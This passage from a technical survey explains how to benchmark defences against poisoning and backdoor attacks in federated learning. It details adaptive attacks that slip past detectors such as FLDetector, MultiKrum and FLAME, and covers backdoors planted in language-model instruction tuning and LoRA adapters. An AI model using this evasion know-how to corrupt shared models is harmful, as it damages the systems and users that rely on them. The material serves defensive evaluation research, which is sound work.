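Client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, $q_{ki}$ is the share of class $i$ in its data, and $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in all the data. $D$ ranges from 0 to 2. In a Fang split with $b=0.9$, each client's share of one class is 0.8 above the overall share, and its shares of the other nine are 0.8 below in total, so $D$ is 1.6.

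Khan and colleagues compared the two splits on FashionMNIST, using the trimmed mean and the same attack as before. The values of $D$ in the table follow from the definitions above. Those in the Dirichlet rows are based on the assumption that the testers divided each class among the clients, which fits the very unequal client sizes in the paper.

| Split | $D$ | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
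|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, $b=0.1$ | near 0 | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Fang, $b=0.9$ | 1.6 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.9 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.4 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

At the most uneven settings, accuracy under attack was 75% with the Fang split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. The groups in the Fang split explain this difference better than heterogeneity does. Under the Fang split, each honest client has several others with very similar data that send similar updates, while a Dirichlet client usually has none. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dirichlet data being more heterogeneous, which they say spreads honest updates further apart and makes a malicious one easier to hide. But by the distance $D$, the Fang split at $b=0.9$ is slightly more uneven than the Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$.

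Unequal client sizes may add to the effect, because a FedAvg client with more data takes more local steps. With 100 clients and $\alpha=0.1$, the standard deviation of client sizes is about 95% of the mean. The result of a single run may therefore depend on whether the malicious clients are large or small, so the tester should repeat the experiment with new random splits.

The choice of split mattered much less for FedRecover. Its shortfall grew from 7 to 12.6 points as $b$ rose from 0.3 to 0.7, and from 8.2 to 13.3 points as $\alpha$ fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

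### Data that already belong to separate clients

Some datasets, such as FEMNIST and StackOverflow, record who produced each example, so the tester can make each person a client. Dao and colleagues also use Sentiment140, a sentiment-analysis dataset with 660,120 users, and posts from 83,293 Reddit users. Only 22% of the papers in the 2023 version of the survey used data divided this way.

Khan and colleagues compared the artificial splits with natural ones by counting the examples and classes each client held. Clients in natural datasets differ widely in both. The Dirichlet split reproduces this variation, while the Fang split makes clients nearly equal in size and usually gives each one every class. The Dirichlet split is therefore the better substitute for a natural one.

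A Dirichlet split captures only some of the differences between clients, because it changes how many examples of each class a client has but not what those examples look like. Two FEMNIST writers may form the same letter differently, and two hospitals may use different scanners. Zhang and colleagues note that current defences mostly address differences in class mix and data quantity, and that little research covers differences in features and data quality. A tester could measure what the Dirichlet split leaves out by comparing results on FEMNIST divided by writer with results on FEMNIST divided by a Dirichlet draw, keeping client sizes the same.

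### How slow training flatters an attack

In the original tests of FedRecover, an attack lowered the accuracy of an MNIST model trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues trained an MNIST model with FedAvg that reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same type of attack lowered its accuracy only to 96%. FedSGD learns slowly because each client takes only one gradient step per round. If malicious clients take part in every round, they have 2,000 chances to corrupt the model instead of 50.

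The number of rounds may not explain the whole difference. The two results come from different studies, and part of the gain could come from better tuning, since Khan and colleagues chose their FedAvg settings carefully for accuracy but followed earlier papers for their FedSGD settings.

Tests by Zhang and colleagues support the general finding. They compared FedSGD with a version of FedAvg that weights all clients equally, which they call FedOpt. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, average accuracy across the defences under the most damaging attack was 29.1% with FedSGD and 54.8% with FedOpt. Without an attack, accuracy was 63% with FedSGD and about 73% with FedOpt, so the attack reduced accuracy by 34 points with FedSGD and about 18 with FedOpt. This comparison is also confounded, because FedSGD had 800 rounds with one local pass each and FedOpt had 500 rounds with five.

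The training method also changes how much uneven data matter. In the same tests, moving from evenly mixed to uneven data lowered the median's average accuracy under attack from 71.4% to 61.0% with FedSGD, but only from 71.7% to 71.0% with FedOpt. Krum's accuracy fell by many points with either method.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors were stronger with several local steps, which let the attacker build up the backdoor without much harm to normal accuracy. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the distributed backdoor's average success rate rose from 54.4% with FedSGD to 71.4% with FedOpt. Testers should therefore choose FedAvg because real systems use it, not because it makes attacks look weak. All 14 company and university software platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer it.

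Slow training can make a recovery method look more useful than it is, because slow training leaves more damage to repair. With FedAvg, FedRecover restored the MNIST and FashionMNIST models completely, but so did retraining from scratch on the honest clients with the same amount of communication. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining for an equivalent 40 rounds reached about 80%. Any test of a recovery method needs to compare it with retraining from scratch that uses the same amount of communication.

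The server's learning rate, which sets how much of the combined update the server applies to the model, also affects the outcome. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate let a backdoor take hold quickly, but honest training also erased it quickly once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to establish and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. Claims about how long a backdoor survives are hard to interpret unless the server's learning rate is reported.

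### Training from scratch or from a finished model

Many backdoor tests start the attack only after the model has converged, meaning that further training barely improves it. This lets the tester reuse the same trained model for many attacks, which saves a great deal of computing. On CIFAR-10, for example, Dao and colleagues train without an attack for 2,000 rounds, attack for 300, then watch for another 300 to see whether the backdoor fades.

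This procedure needs care when the model was trained without the defence. A clipping rule, for example, changes how far the model moves in each round, so the clients' updates may look unusual just after the server starts clipping. Dao and colleagues therefore run 300 attack-free rounds with the defence on before the attack starts.

Tests that start from a converged model also miss any harm that a defence does to early learning. Zhang and colleagues found that some defences converged slowly on uneven data because they filtered updates strictly, and that these defences needed a lower learning rate. To detect such harm, Dao and colleagues measure each defence's effect on normal accuracy by training from scratch with no attack.

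When the attack should start depends on the system. If a company keeps updating a model that already works, the tester should attack a model that has converged. If the clients are training a new model together, the tester should allow the attack to begin in the first round.

### Text, tables and language models

Most defence papers test only image classifiers. Chen and colleagues included text and tables in their backdoor tests, but they used a different kind of neural network for each type of data, so their results do not separate the effect of the data from that of the network. They also used no poisoning defence, so the results do not show whether defences that work on images work on other types of data.

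Some evidence on defences for language models comes from *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026). Ten clients trained two language models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer trivia questions. All the clients were honest, but some of their data came from poisoned public sources. The clients used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, called adapters.

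When 10% of all the training data contained the backdoor, the attack succeeded on 93% to 99.5% of triggered questions. It was more effective when the poisoned data was spread across all ten clients. With 2% of every client's data poisoned, the success rate was over 70%. When four of the clients had 10% of their data poisoned, it was a little over 60%, although this was twice as much poisoned data in total.

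Zhao and colleagues then tested three defences. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed beyond that point, as expected from the theory of robust aggregation. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, gave little protection even below half. None of the clients were malicious, so a tester who counts only malicious clients would miss this threat.

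Krum and FreqFed lowered normal accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, but the clients had evenly mixed data. Krum keeps a single client's update, which does little harm when each client's data are representative of the whole. Krum would probably lower accuracy more if the clients' questions covered different subjects.

LoRA also changes what a defence can inspect. An adapter consists of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the model's weights change by their product $BA$. Many systems average the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client sends $A=B=1$ while another sends $A=B=-1$. Each update alone would raise the weight by 1, but both averages are zero, so the weight does not change. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this separation to corrupt the model while evading conventional defences, and demonstrates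 it on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. A test on ordinary image models, where clients send the whole update, would not reveal this weakness.

### A minimum set of conditions

A test of a poisoning defence should meet at least these conditions:

1. **Two datasets on which the attack clearly harms an undefended model.** Otherwise the tester cannot tell a good defence from an easy task, and a single dataset can reverse the ranking of defences.
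2. **One dataset with natural clients.** Artificial splits leave out differences such as handwriting or writing style.
3. **An evenly mixed split and at least two Dirichlet splits of the same data.** Comparing them shows how quickly the defence weakens as clients become less alike. The tester should state the exact method, $\alpha$, the distance $D$ and the range of client sizes, and repeat each split with new random draws.
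4. **FedAvg, tuned for good accuracy before any attack.** It is the usual choice in practice, and poor tuning exaggerates the damage from untargeted attacks. If a defence's proof covers only FedSGD, the tester can add FedSGD as a separate result.
5. **Normal accuracy from scratch, and an attack that starts when a real one could.** A converged model can hide the harm from a defence that slows learning.
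6. **The same scale as the intended system.** FLDetector and FedRecover, for example, rely on each client's past updates, so they do not suit cross-device training.
7. **The same type of data and model as the intended system.** A defence for language-model adapters needs a test on adapters, averaged in the way the real server would average them.

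## Choosing the poisoning attacks and adapting them to the defence

A defence that stops one attack can fail against another. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FLDetector on FashionMNIST with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. When the attackers reversed the signs of their updates, the model misclassified 11.8% of images, compared with 11.5% without an attack. Under an optimised attack called Min-Max, it misclassified 82.5%. Testing only sign reversal would have made the defence look successful, so a poisoning test needs several types of attack, including one designed against the defence under test.

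### A sufficient set of attacks

The simplest attacks imitate faults. A client sends random noise, reverses the signs of its update, flips bits in it or trains on wrong labels. These attacks need no information about other clients, and a defence that fails against them will probably also fail against broken hardware or a labelling mistake.

Simple attacks are too weak to test a defence on their own, but they sometimes do more harm than sophisticated ones. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran six known attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule. Sign reversal, a simple attack, lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while none of the other five lowered it by more than 1.3.

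Statistical attacks hide within the normal variation of honest updates. In A Little Is Enough, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced in 2019, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each parameter $j$. They all send

$$x_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j.$$

The attackers choose $z$ so that they and the honest clients even further out together form a majority. The median then falls at the attackers' value or beyond it. If the honest values follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, 10 attackers among 50 clients can send about 0.95, and 20 can send about 0.83. The shift is small, but the attackers repeat it in every parameter and every round.

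Optimised attacks look for the most harmful update that the server will accept. The attack that Fang and colleagues published in 2020 pushes each parameter against the direction in which honest clients are moving it:

$$x_j = -\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j).$$

The attacker sets the size $\gamma$ to suit the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 attack instead starts from the honest mean and searches each round for the largest harmful step that gets past the rule. On the most uneven Dirichlet split of FashionMNIST, Fang's attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean to 59%, and Khan and colleagues found that the 2021 attack lowered it to 51%.

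### Min-Max and the spread of honest updates

Min-Max, also by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, is for an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule. It relies on the fact that most rules distrust updates that lie far from the others. Let $g_1,\dots,g_h$ be the honest updates, $\bar g$ their mean and $p$ a harmful direction, such as the opposite of $\bar g$. The attacker sends $x=\bar g+\gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies

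$$\max_i \|x-g_i\| \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|.$$

The malicious update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

Suppose the model has one parameter and the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so the largest gap between any two is 0.4. An attacker who wants to push the value down must stay within 0.4 of the highest honest value, 1.2, so it can go no lower than 0.8. If the honest clients send 0, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 2 and the attacker can go as low as 0. The table adds two such attackers to the three honest clients.

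| Honest updates | Honest mean | Attackers' value | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest clients' average update is the same in both cases. The attack shortens the training step by a fifth when the clients' data are similar, and stops it altogether when their data differ widely. In the second case, a distance-based filter tight enough to reject the attackers' updates would also reject the honest client that sent 0.

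Attackers have a further advantage in models with many parameters. Suppose every honest update lies at a distance $r$ from the mean and the deviations point in unrelated directions. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt2\,r$ apart, so an attacker can also move a distance $r$ from the mean without standing out more than an honest update does. The honest deviations largely cancel out in the average, but the malicious ones add up because they all point in the same direction.

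### Three types of backdoor trigger

A test of backdoor defences needs at least three types of trigger:

- A fixed trigger is a set pattern, such as a small square of pixels in one corner.
- An edge-case trigger uses rare inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, with no added pattern.
- An optimised trigger is a pattern that the attacker adjusts to the current model. *A3FL* (2023) describes one that the attacker optimises to survive even if the shared model were trained to unlearn it. IBA also belongs to this type.

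Dao and colleagues compared these triggers in a setting where 10% of clients were malicious and updates were combined using a plain mean. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Optimised (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Optimised (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% |

Edge-case inputs were the weakest trigger on CIFAR-10 but the second strongest on FEMNIST, so a tester can't know in advance which trigger will be hardest to defend against. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's weaker result on FEMNIST to the dataset's small greyscale images, which leave less room to design a pattern.

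Optimised triggers also need a separate baseline. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning, because the trigger already resembled the target class closely enough to fool a clean model. No aggregation rule can be expected to remove that part of the effect, since no malicious update caused it. The tester should measure the success rate on a clean model and report it next to the rate after poisoning.

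### How to build an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of the defence. The procedure has five steps.

**1. Write the defence's acceptance check as a constraint.** Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, did this for several defences:

| Defence | What the server does | What the attacker must satisfy |
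|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | Shrinks updates longer than $\tau$ | Length of at most $\tau$ |
| FLAME | Clips long updates, then keeps the largest group of updates with similar directions | Short enough to escape clipping, and at an angle to honest updates no wider than the widest between two honest ones |
| MDAM | Averages the $n-f$ clients whose momentum vectors lie closest together | No further from honest vectors than the most distant honest pair |

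Some applications add constraints of their own. An attacker on a control system, for example, may have to send readings that obey physical laws.

**2. Maximising the harm within the constraint.** For untargeted poisoning, the tester picks a harmful direction and increases the step until the check fails. Khan and colleagues list three candidate directions, based on the honest mean, the signs of that mean and the standard deviation of each parameter. For a backdoor, Yang and colleagues start from the poisoned update and move it towards the honest mean only as far as the check requires. Suppose the backdoor needs an update of −2. If the honest updates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the attacker has to move to 0.8 and keeps about 7% of the intended deviation from the mean. If they are more spread out, at 0, 1 and 2, the attacker can stop at 0 and keep about 33%.

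**3. Checking that the server accepts the update.** In every round, the tester should record which malicious updates the server kept, clipped or rejected. If it rejected all of them, the constraint may be wrong, so the result is not yet evidence that the defence works. Guo and colleagues checked this for MultiKrum by plotting its distance scores, and found that their malicious updates scored about the same as honest ones.

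**4. Testers should tune the attack as carefully as the defence.** Tuning the defence but running the attack with its default settings gives the defence an unfair advantage. Pang and colleagues, for example, tried values from 1 to 8 for one limit in their attack before settling on 2.5.

**5. Comparing the harm with and without the defence.** This takes four runs: with and without the attack, each with and without the defence. The defence has helped if the attack lowers accuracy by 80 points without it but only 30 with it, and has done nothing if accuracy falls by 30 points either way. Measuring the damage is also the only way to tell whether an attack weakened to get past the check still does much harm once the server accepts it.

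### An adaptive test of FLDetector

Yang and colleagues thought FLDetector would be hard to attack directly because it uses each client's history, so they used a general attack instead. Khan and colleagues found a way to attack FLDetector directly, using its own formula.

FLDetector predicts what each client will send. The server takes client $k$'s previous update and corrects it for the change in the model since then:

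$$\hat g_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat H_t(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$, and $\hat H_t$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the model changes. The client's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. The server groups clients by score, treats the group with the highest average score as malicious, removes those clients and restarts training.

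The attacker can calculate the same prediction. It sends the predicted update plus a deviation $P$ in a harmful direction, and gives $P$ the length of an average prediction error:

$$g_t^k=\hat g_t^k+P,\qquad \|P\|=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat g_t^i-g_t^i\|.$$

Suppose four honest clients have prediction errors of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6. The attacker deviates by their average, 1.0, which puts its score in the middle of the honest scores. If the server splits the five scores into two groups, the client with 1.6 is alone in the suspicious group, so the server expels an honest client and keeps the attacker.

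The formula also lets deviations accumulate, because each prediction starts from the attacker's own previous update. If $P$ points the same way for ten rounds, the attacker's update ends up about ten times the average error away from where it would otherwise have been, although no single round looks unusual.

The table shows Khan and colleagues' results when 20% of clients are malicious. A false negative is a missed attacker, and a false positive is an honest client that was removed.

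| Dataset | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedSGD: honest clients removed | FedAvg: attackers missed | FedAvg: honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The results on MNIST and FashionMNIST are the clearest evidence. FLDetector caught every attacker on both datasets when the attack was not adaptive, but with FedAvg it caught none when the attack was adaptive. The FEMNIST result adds little because FLDetector had already missed every attacker on that dataset when the attack was not adaptive.

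On FashionMNIST with FedSGD, the server caught 70% of attackers but also removed 62% of honest clients, which is hardly better than expelling clients at random. The false negatives alone would make this result look like a partial success. Khan and colleagues also tested smaller shares of attackers. FLDetector caught every attacker in two of the 32 combinations, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, but it removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients in those cases.

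The test covers the third step of the procedure but not the fifth, because it measures which attackers escaped detection and not how much accuracy the model lost. An attacker confined to average-sized errors might do little damage. Khan and colleagues measured how poor detection affects FedRecover, which needs a list of attackers before it can repair a model. They set the detection errors by hand on FEMNIST, where accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% after one. With 30% of attackers missed and 30% of honest clients wrongly excluded, FedRecover reached only 67%. Doubling the number of initial rounds in which clients send exact updates raised this to 70%.

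### Hiding the poison in a small part of the model

Most model-poisoning attacks change every parameter, which makes the whole update look unusual. Guo and colleagues wrap an existing attack in a method that confines it to a narrow path through the network, which they call a pill. The attacker:

1. starts from a random neuron in the first layer and follows the strongest connections through the network, usually keeping one neuron or channel per layer;
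2. runs the existing attack but keeps only the changes to parameters on that path;
3. inserts them into an estimate of an honest update, which it gets by averaging the clean updates of the compromised clients;
4. gradually cuts the connections between the path and the rest of the model, so that honest training does not dilute the poison;
5. rescales the result until its direction and distance resemble those of honest updates.

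The table gives the share of FashionMNIST images that the model misclassified when the attackers reversed signs, with evenly mixed data and 20% of clients malicious. Without an attack, the share was between 10% and 13%.

| Aggregation rule or defence | Sign reversal | Sign reversal in a pill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 94.3% | 66.7% |
| MultiKrum | 10.8% | 76.4% |
| Median | 13.6% | 52.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.6% | 31.4% |
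| FLDetector | 11.8% | 64.6% |
| FLTrust | 11.4% | 11.5% |

Adding the pill made an attack that four of the defences had blocked do serious damage. With no defence, the pill weakened the attack, because it left most of the parameters unpoisoned to avoid detection. It also reduced the damage in some cases where the original attack already got through. For example, the Krum attack, which Fang and colleagues designed against Krum, caused an error rate of 78.6% under FLDetector without the pill and 63.7% with it.

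Guo and colleagues combined four attacks with seven aggregation rules. The pill increased the error rate in 23 of the 28 combinations on evenly mixed data. They report the same count for uneven data, but their table shows 21. A tester should therefore run each attack with and without the pill and report whichever result is worse for the defence.

The pill method was much less effective with fewer attackers, except against FLDetector. Under MultiKrum, sign reversal in a pill caused an error rate of 76.4% when 20% of clients were malicious and 16.2% when 10% were. Under FLDetector, the error rate was 69.9% even with 10% of clients malicious.

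### Exploiting late updates

In semi-asynchronous training, the server does not wait for slow clients. It collects updates for a fixed time and combines whatever has arrived. Slow clients may have started from a model that is several rounds old, so honest updates differ more than usual. PoiSAFL exploits the server's tolerance for old updates to hide poisoned ones.

The attacker keeps an honest model that one of its own clients trained several rounds earlier, as old as the oldest update the server normally accepts. It uses this old model to set two limits. The malicious model's error may be at most 2.5 times the old model's, and its distance from the current shared model at most 0.8 times the old model's. The attacker then trains a "seed" model to misclassify everything. For each malicious client, it trains another model to imitate the seed while still getting enough answers right to meet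 the error limit, and scales the result to meet the distance limit. Training on real data also keeps the model's predictions confident, which helps it get past defences that reject uncertain models.

Pang and colleagues tested this with 60 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on evenly mixed FashionMNIST data. Accuracy without an attack was about 89% to 90%. The attacker in the third column does not know the defence, while the one in the last column does and drops whichever limits that defence does not check.

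| Defence | Strongest of six earlier attacks | PoiSAFL, defence unknown | PoiSAFL, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.1 | 58.8 | 79.0 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 12.7 | 69.3 |
| Loss-based rejection | 0.6 | 47.8 | 79.5 |
| AFLGuard (compares updates with one from trusted data) | 0.2 | 17.6 | 38.4 |
| FLARE (compares the models' second-to-last layers) | 21.8 | 22.9 | 50.3 |

A 79-point drop in accuracy leaves the model guessing at random among ten classes. Loss-based rejection looked almost perfect against the six earlier attacks but failed completely against one adapted to its check.

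Part of PoiSAFL's advantage comes from how often its attackers report. They send an update in every round, while those in the earlier attacks train at their normal speeds, which range from one to six time units. If ten clients have each speed, PoiSAFL's 12 attackers send about 39% of the updates in an average round, compared with about 22% for the others. A fair comparison would have attackers report equally often in every attack. They do so in the two PoiSAFL columns, which are therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the defence.

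PoiSAFL was not always the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 against the FLARE defence, it lowered accuracy by 21.6 points when the attacker did not know which defence was in use, while simple label flipping lowered it by 44.6.

### Errors in attack code

Bugs in an attack's code can make the attack look more dangerous than it is, or a defence look stronger than it is. Dao and colleagues reviewed the published code of several backdoor attacks while building BackFed. They concluded in the 2026 version of their paper that bugs had inflated the reported performance of several of these attacks. They found four kinds of error.

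**Triggers added after preprocessing.** Most of the programs add the trigger after converting the image into the form the model expects, but a real attacker has to put it on the original image. Suppose a program scales pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, so that black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. A trigger pixel set to 3 then corresponds to a brightness of 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1 that an image file can contain.

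**Impossible pixel values.** A3FL's code allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, but the valid range was 0 to 1, according to Dao and colleagues. The attack became significantly less effective when they corrected this. The valid range depends on the preprocessing. A range of −2 to 2 would be right in the example above, but not for an image that the program has only scaled to between 0 and 1.

Neurotoxin's code used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to measure its success. The model may have memorised those examples, so the result is little evidence of how well the backdoor works on new inputs. Neurotoxin also tested only whether the backdoor made the model misclassify one class as one other. Most studies test whether it makes the model misclassify every class as the target, so their success rates are not comparable with Neurotoxin's.

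The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, included a version of the DeepSight defence that calculated some distances wrongly. This error made DeepSight much worse at spotting malicious updates.

The tester can catch the first two errors by saving some triggered images as ordinary image files, loading them again and measuring the success rate on those. To catch the third, the program can compare the training and test examples and stop if any match.

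Bugs that weaken an attack are hard to notice, because a failed attack looks like a successful defence. The tester should first reproduce the attack's published result without a defence, and the defence's published result against an older attack. When Khan and colleagues ran the second check on FedRecover, they could not reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times higher.

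### Weak and strong attackers side by side

A test that leaves out the strongest attacker, who knows the defence and sees every honest update, goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. The defence may not stay secret, because the software may be public and an attacker can learn from the server's behaviour. For example, *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues) describes how 3DFed uses an indicator to find out whether the server accepted its update, then adjusts the next one. The usual objection to adaptive tests is that a real attacker would not know or see this much, which is fair when a test reports only the strongest attacker and presents the result as the likely damage.

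Limited knowledge may also be enough for an attacker, as Mozaffari and colleagues found using data from only five compromised clients. PoiSAFL likewise did most of its damage to the median without knowledge of the defence or access to any honest client's update.

Yang and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule and whether they see honest updates. Testers can turn these two questions into four attackers and report a result for each, with the number of malicious clients and everything else unchanged:

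| Attacker | Knows the defence | Sees honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | No | No |
| Knows the rule only | Yes | No |
| Sees the updates only | No | Yes |
| Strongest | Yes | Yes |

A defence that fails against the weakest attacker is unsuitable, however realistic the stronger attackers are. If it fails only when the attacker sees honest updates, encrypting the connections may remove much of the risk. If it fails as soon as the attacker knows the rule, the operator has to assume that it will eventually fail. The strongest attacker may break every defence in a comparison, and then only the results for weaker attackers can help an operator choose a defence.

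## Scoring a poisoning defence

A poisoning test records the model's accuracy in every round, the attack success rate, and which updates the server accepted. Testers reduce this record to a few scores, and their choice of scores can change which of two defences ranks higher.

### Accuracy, with and without an attack

The basic score for untargeted poisoning is the loss of accuracy under attack. A defence can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks, so the tester also needs the accuracy of a model trained from scratch with the defence and no attack. Dao and colleagues measured this for the plain mean and seven robust rules. The plain mean reached 74.8%, norm clipping 73.3%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. RLR, which reverses the server's step for parameters on which too few clients agree, reached 27.9%. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates, reached 10.2%.

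RLR would rank first if defences were scored on attack success rate alone. On FEMNIST it held four of five backdoors to a success rate of 0.3% or less, the best record of any rule in the test. These figures come from the 2025 version of the benchmark. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Dao and colleagues also report that some defences severely reduce accuracy.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten equally common classes and an attack reduces its accuracy on one class to zero, overall accuracy falls only to 81%. The damage is even harder to see when the affected class is rare. If 5% of skin lesions are cancers, a model that labels every lesion harmless is 95% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each class, would be 50%.

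### Attack success over time

The attack success rate should count only triggered inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Otherwise a perfect, unpoisoned model would score 10% on ten equally common classes.

Backdoor success can change a lot from one round to the next, so the final round is a poor summary. Chen and colleagues use the last tenth of the rounds instead. If $s_t$ is the success rate in round $t$ and $m$ is the number of rounds in that last tenth, they report

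$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}s_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}(s_t-\mu)^2}.$$

Their printed formula adds up one round more than it divides by, so a steady 100% over 100 rounds would score 110%. They call $\sigma$ a variance, but it is a standard deviation. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time in every round and one that alternates between 20% and 100% both have a mean of 60%, but $\sigma$ is 0 for the steady attack and 40 points for the alternating one. Testing only the final round would give 20% or 100% for the alternating attack, depending on when training stopped.

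Chen and colleagues calculate the same two numbers for normal accuracy and for the accuracy lost in untargeted attacks. In their practical setting, several backdoors with high average success also had a large $\sigma$, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the two tabular datasets.

Dao and colleagues report three scores: the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest success rate in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack in which the success rate stays above 50%. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, where 10% of clients are malicious and clients are selected at random.

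| Trigger and aggregation rule | Last 30 rounds | Peak | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, plain mean | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Fixed pattern, median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Fixed pattern, Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |
| Fixed pattern, RLR | 11.3% | 100% | 97 |
| Edge-case, plain mean | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |

The median was no better than the plain mean against the fixed pattern when judged by the last 30 rounds. But after the attack ended, the backdoor faded within six rounds under the median and lasted 263 rounds under the mean. The backdoor peaked higher under the median, though, which matters if the operator sends every round's model to users.

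Lifespan can also be misleading. The edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero because its success rate hovered just below the 50% threshold, and it may have stayed there long after the attack. Dao and colleagues watched for only 300 rounds, so a lifespan of 299 means "at least 299". RLR's 11.3% average, 100% peak and 97-round lifespan suggest large swings in the attack's success rate. One possible cause is a model so damaged that it assigns most inputs to one class, which gives a success rate near 100% whenever that class is the target.

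An optimised trigger's success rate also means little without its success rate on a clean model. The IBA trigger succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under the plain mean and most of the robust rules. If it also succeeded 60% of the time on a clean model, the poisoned updates would account for only 40 percentage points.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Some defences try to identify malicious updates, and their detection can be scored directly. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the defence flags. Dao and colleagues calculate both only in rounds with at least one attacker. In rounds without attackers, they use the false positive rate, which is the share of honest updates that the defence flags.

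The table gives the results for the edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 46.6%. BackdoorIndicator adds its own task to the shared model and uses it to look for backdoored updates.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 83.5% | 83.5% | 35.4% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 13.6% | 99.2% | 24.4% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
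| DeepSight | 5.4% | 7.7% | 49.7% |
| FLAME | 2.6% | 7.0% | 58.0% |

BackdoorIndicator had the best recall and the lowest attack success, but only by flagging nearly every client. Its false positive rate was 99.1%, and its normal accuracy was 61.3%, the lowest of the six detectors tested. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 clients picked per round, flagging every update would give 100% recall and about 15% precision. FLAME's precision was far below 15%, so it did worse than flagging clients at random. Removing mostly honest updates gives the attackers more weight, which probably explains why the backdoor succeeded more often with FLAME than without it.

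MultiKrum's figures need a different caution, because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. It removed exactly that many updates. For each malicious update it missed, it therefore removed an honest one, so its precision and recall are always equal. Its false positive rate of zero is also automatic, because it removes no updates in a round without attackers.

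Even with that help, detecting most of the malicious updates did not guarantee protection. MultiKrum found 81.8% of them in the IBA attack, but the trigger still worked every time. The missed updates may have been enough to strengthen a trigger that already fooled the clean model. Detection also varied between datasets. MultiKrum's recall was above 80% for all five triggers on CIFAR-10 but never above 37% on FEMNIST. DeepSight's recall for the fixed pattern rose from 10.4% on CIFAR-10 to 93.7% on FEMNIST.

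In tests by Dao and colleagues, FLDetector's weakness was that it missed four attackers in five. They conclude that it harms the model by removing too many honest clients, but their figures do not support this. Its false positive rate was 5%, and its normal accuracy of 74.1% was the highest of the six defences.

### The average attack and the worst attack

A tester who runs several attacks has to decide how to combine the results. The table compares attack success rates from Dao and colleagues for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 when attackers poison over many rounds and when they poison in a single round with enlarged updates.

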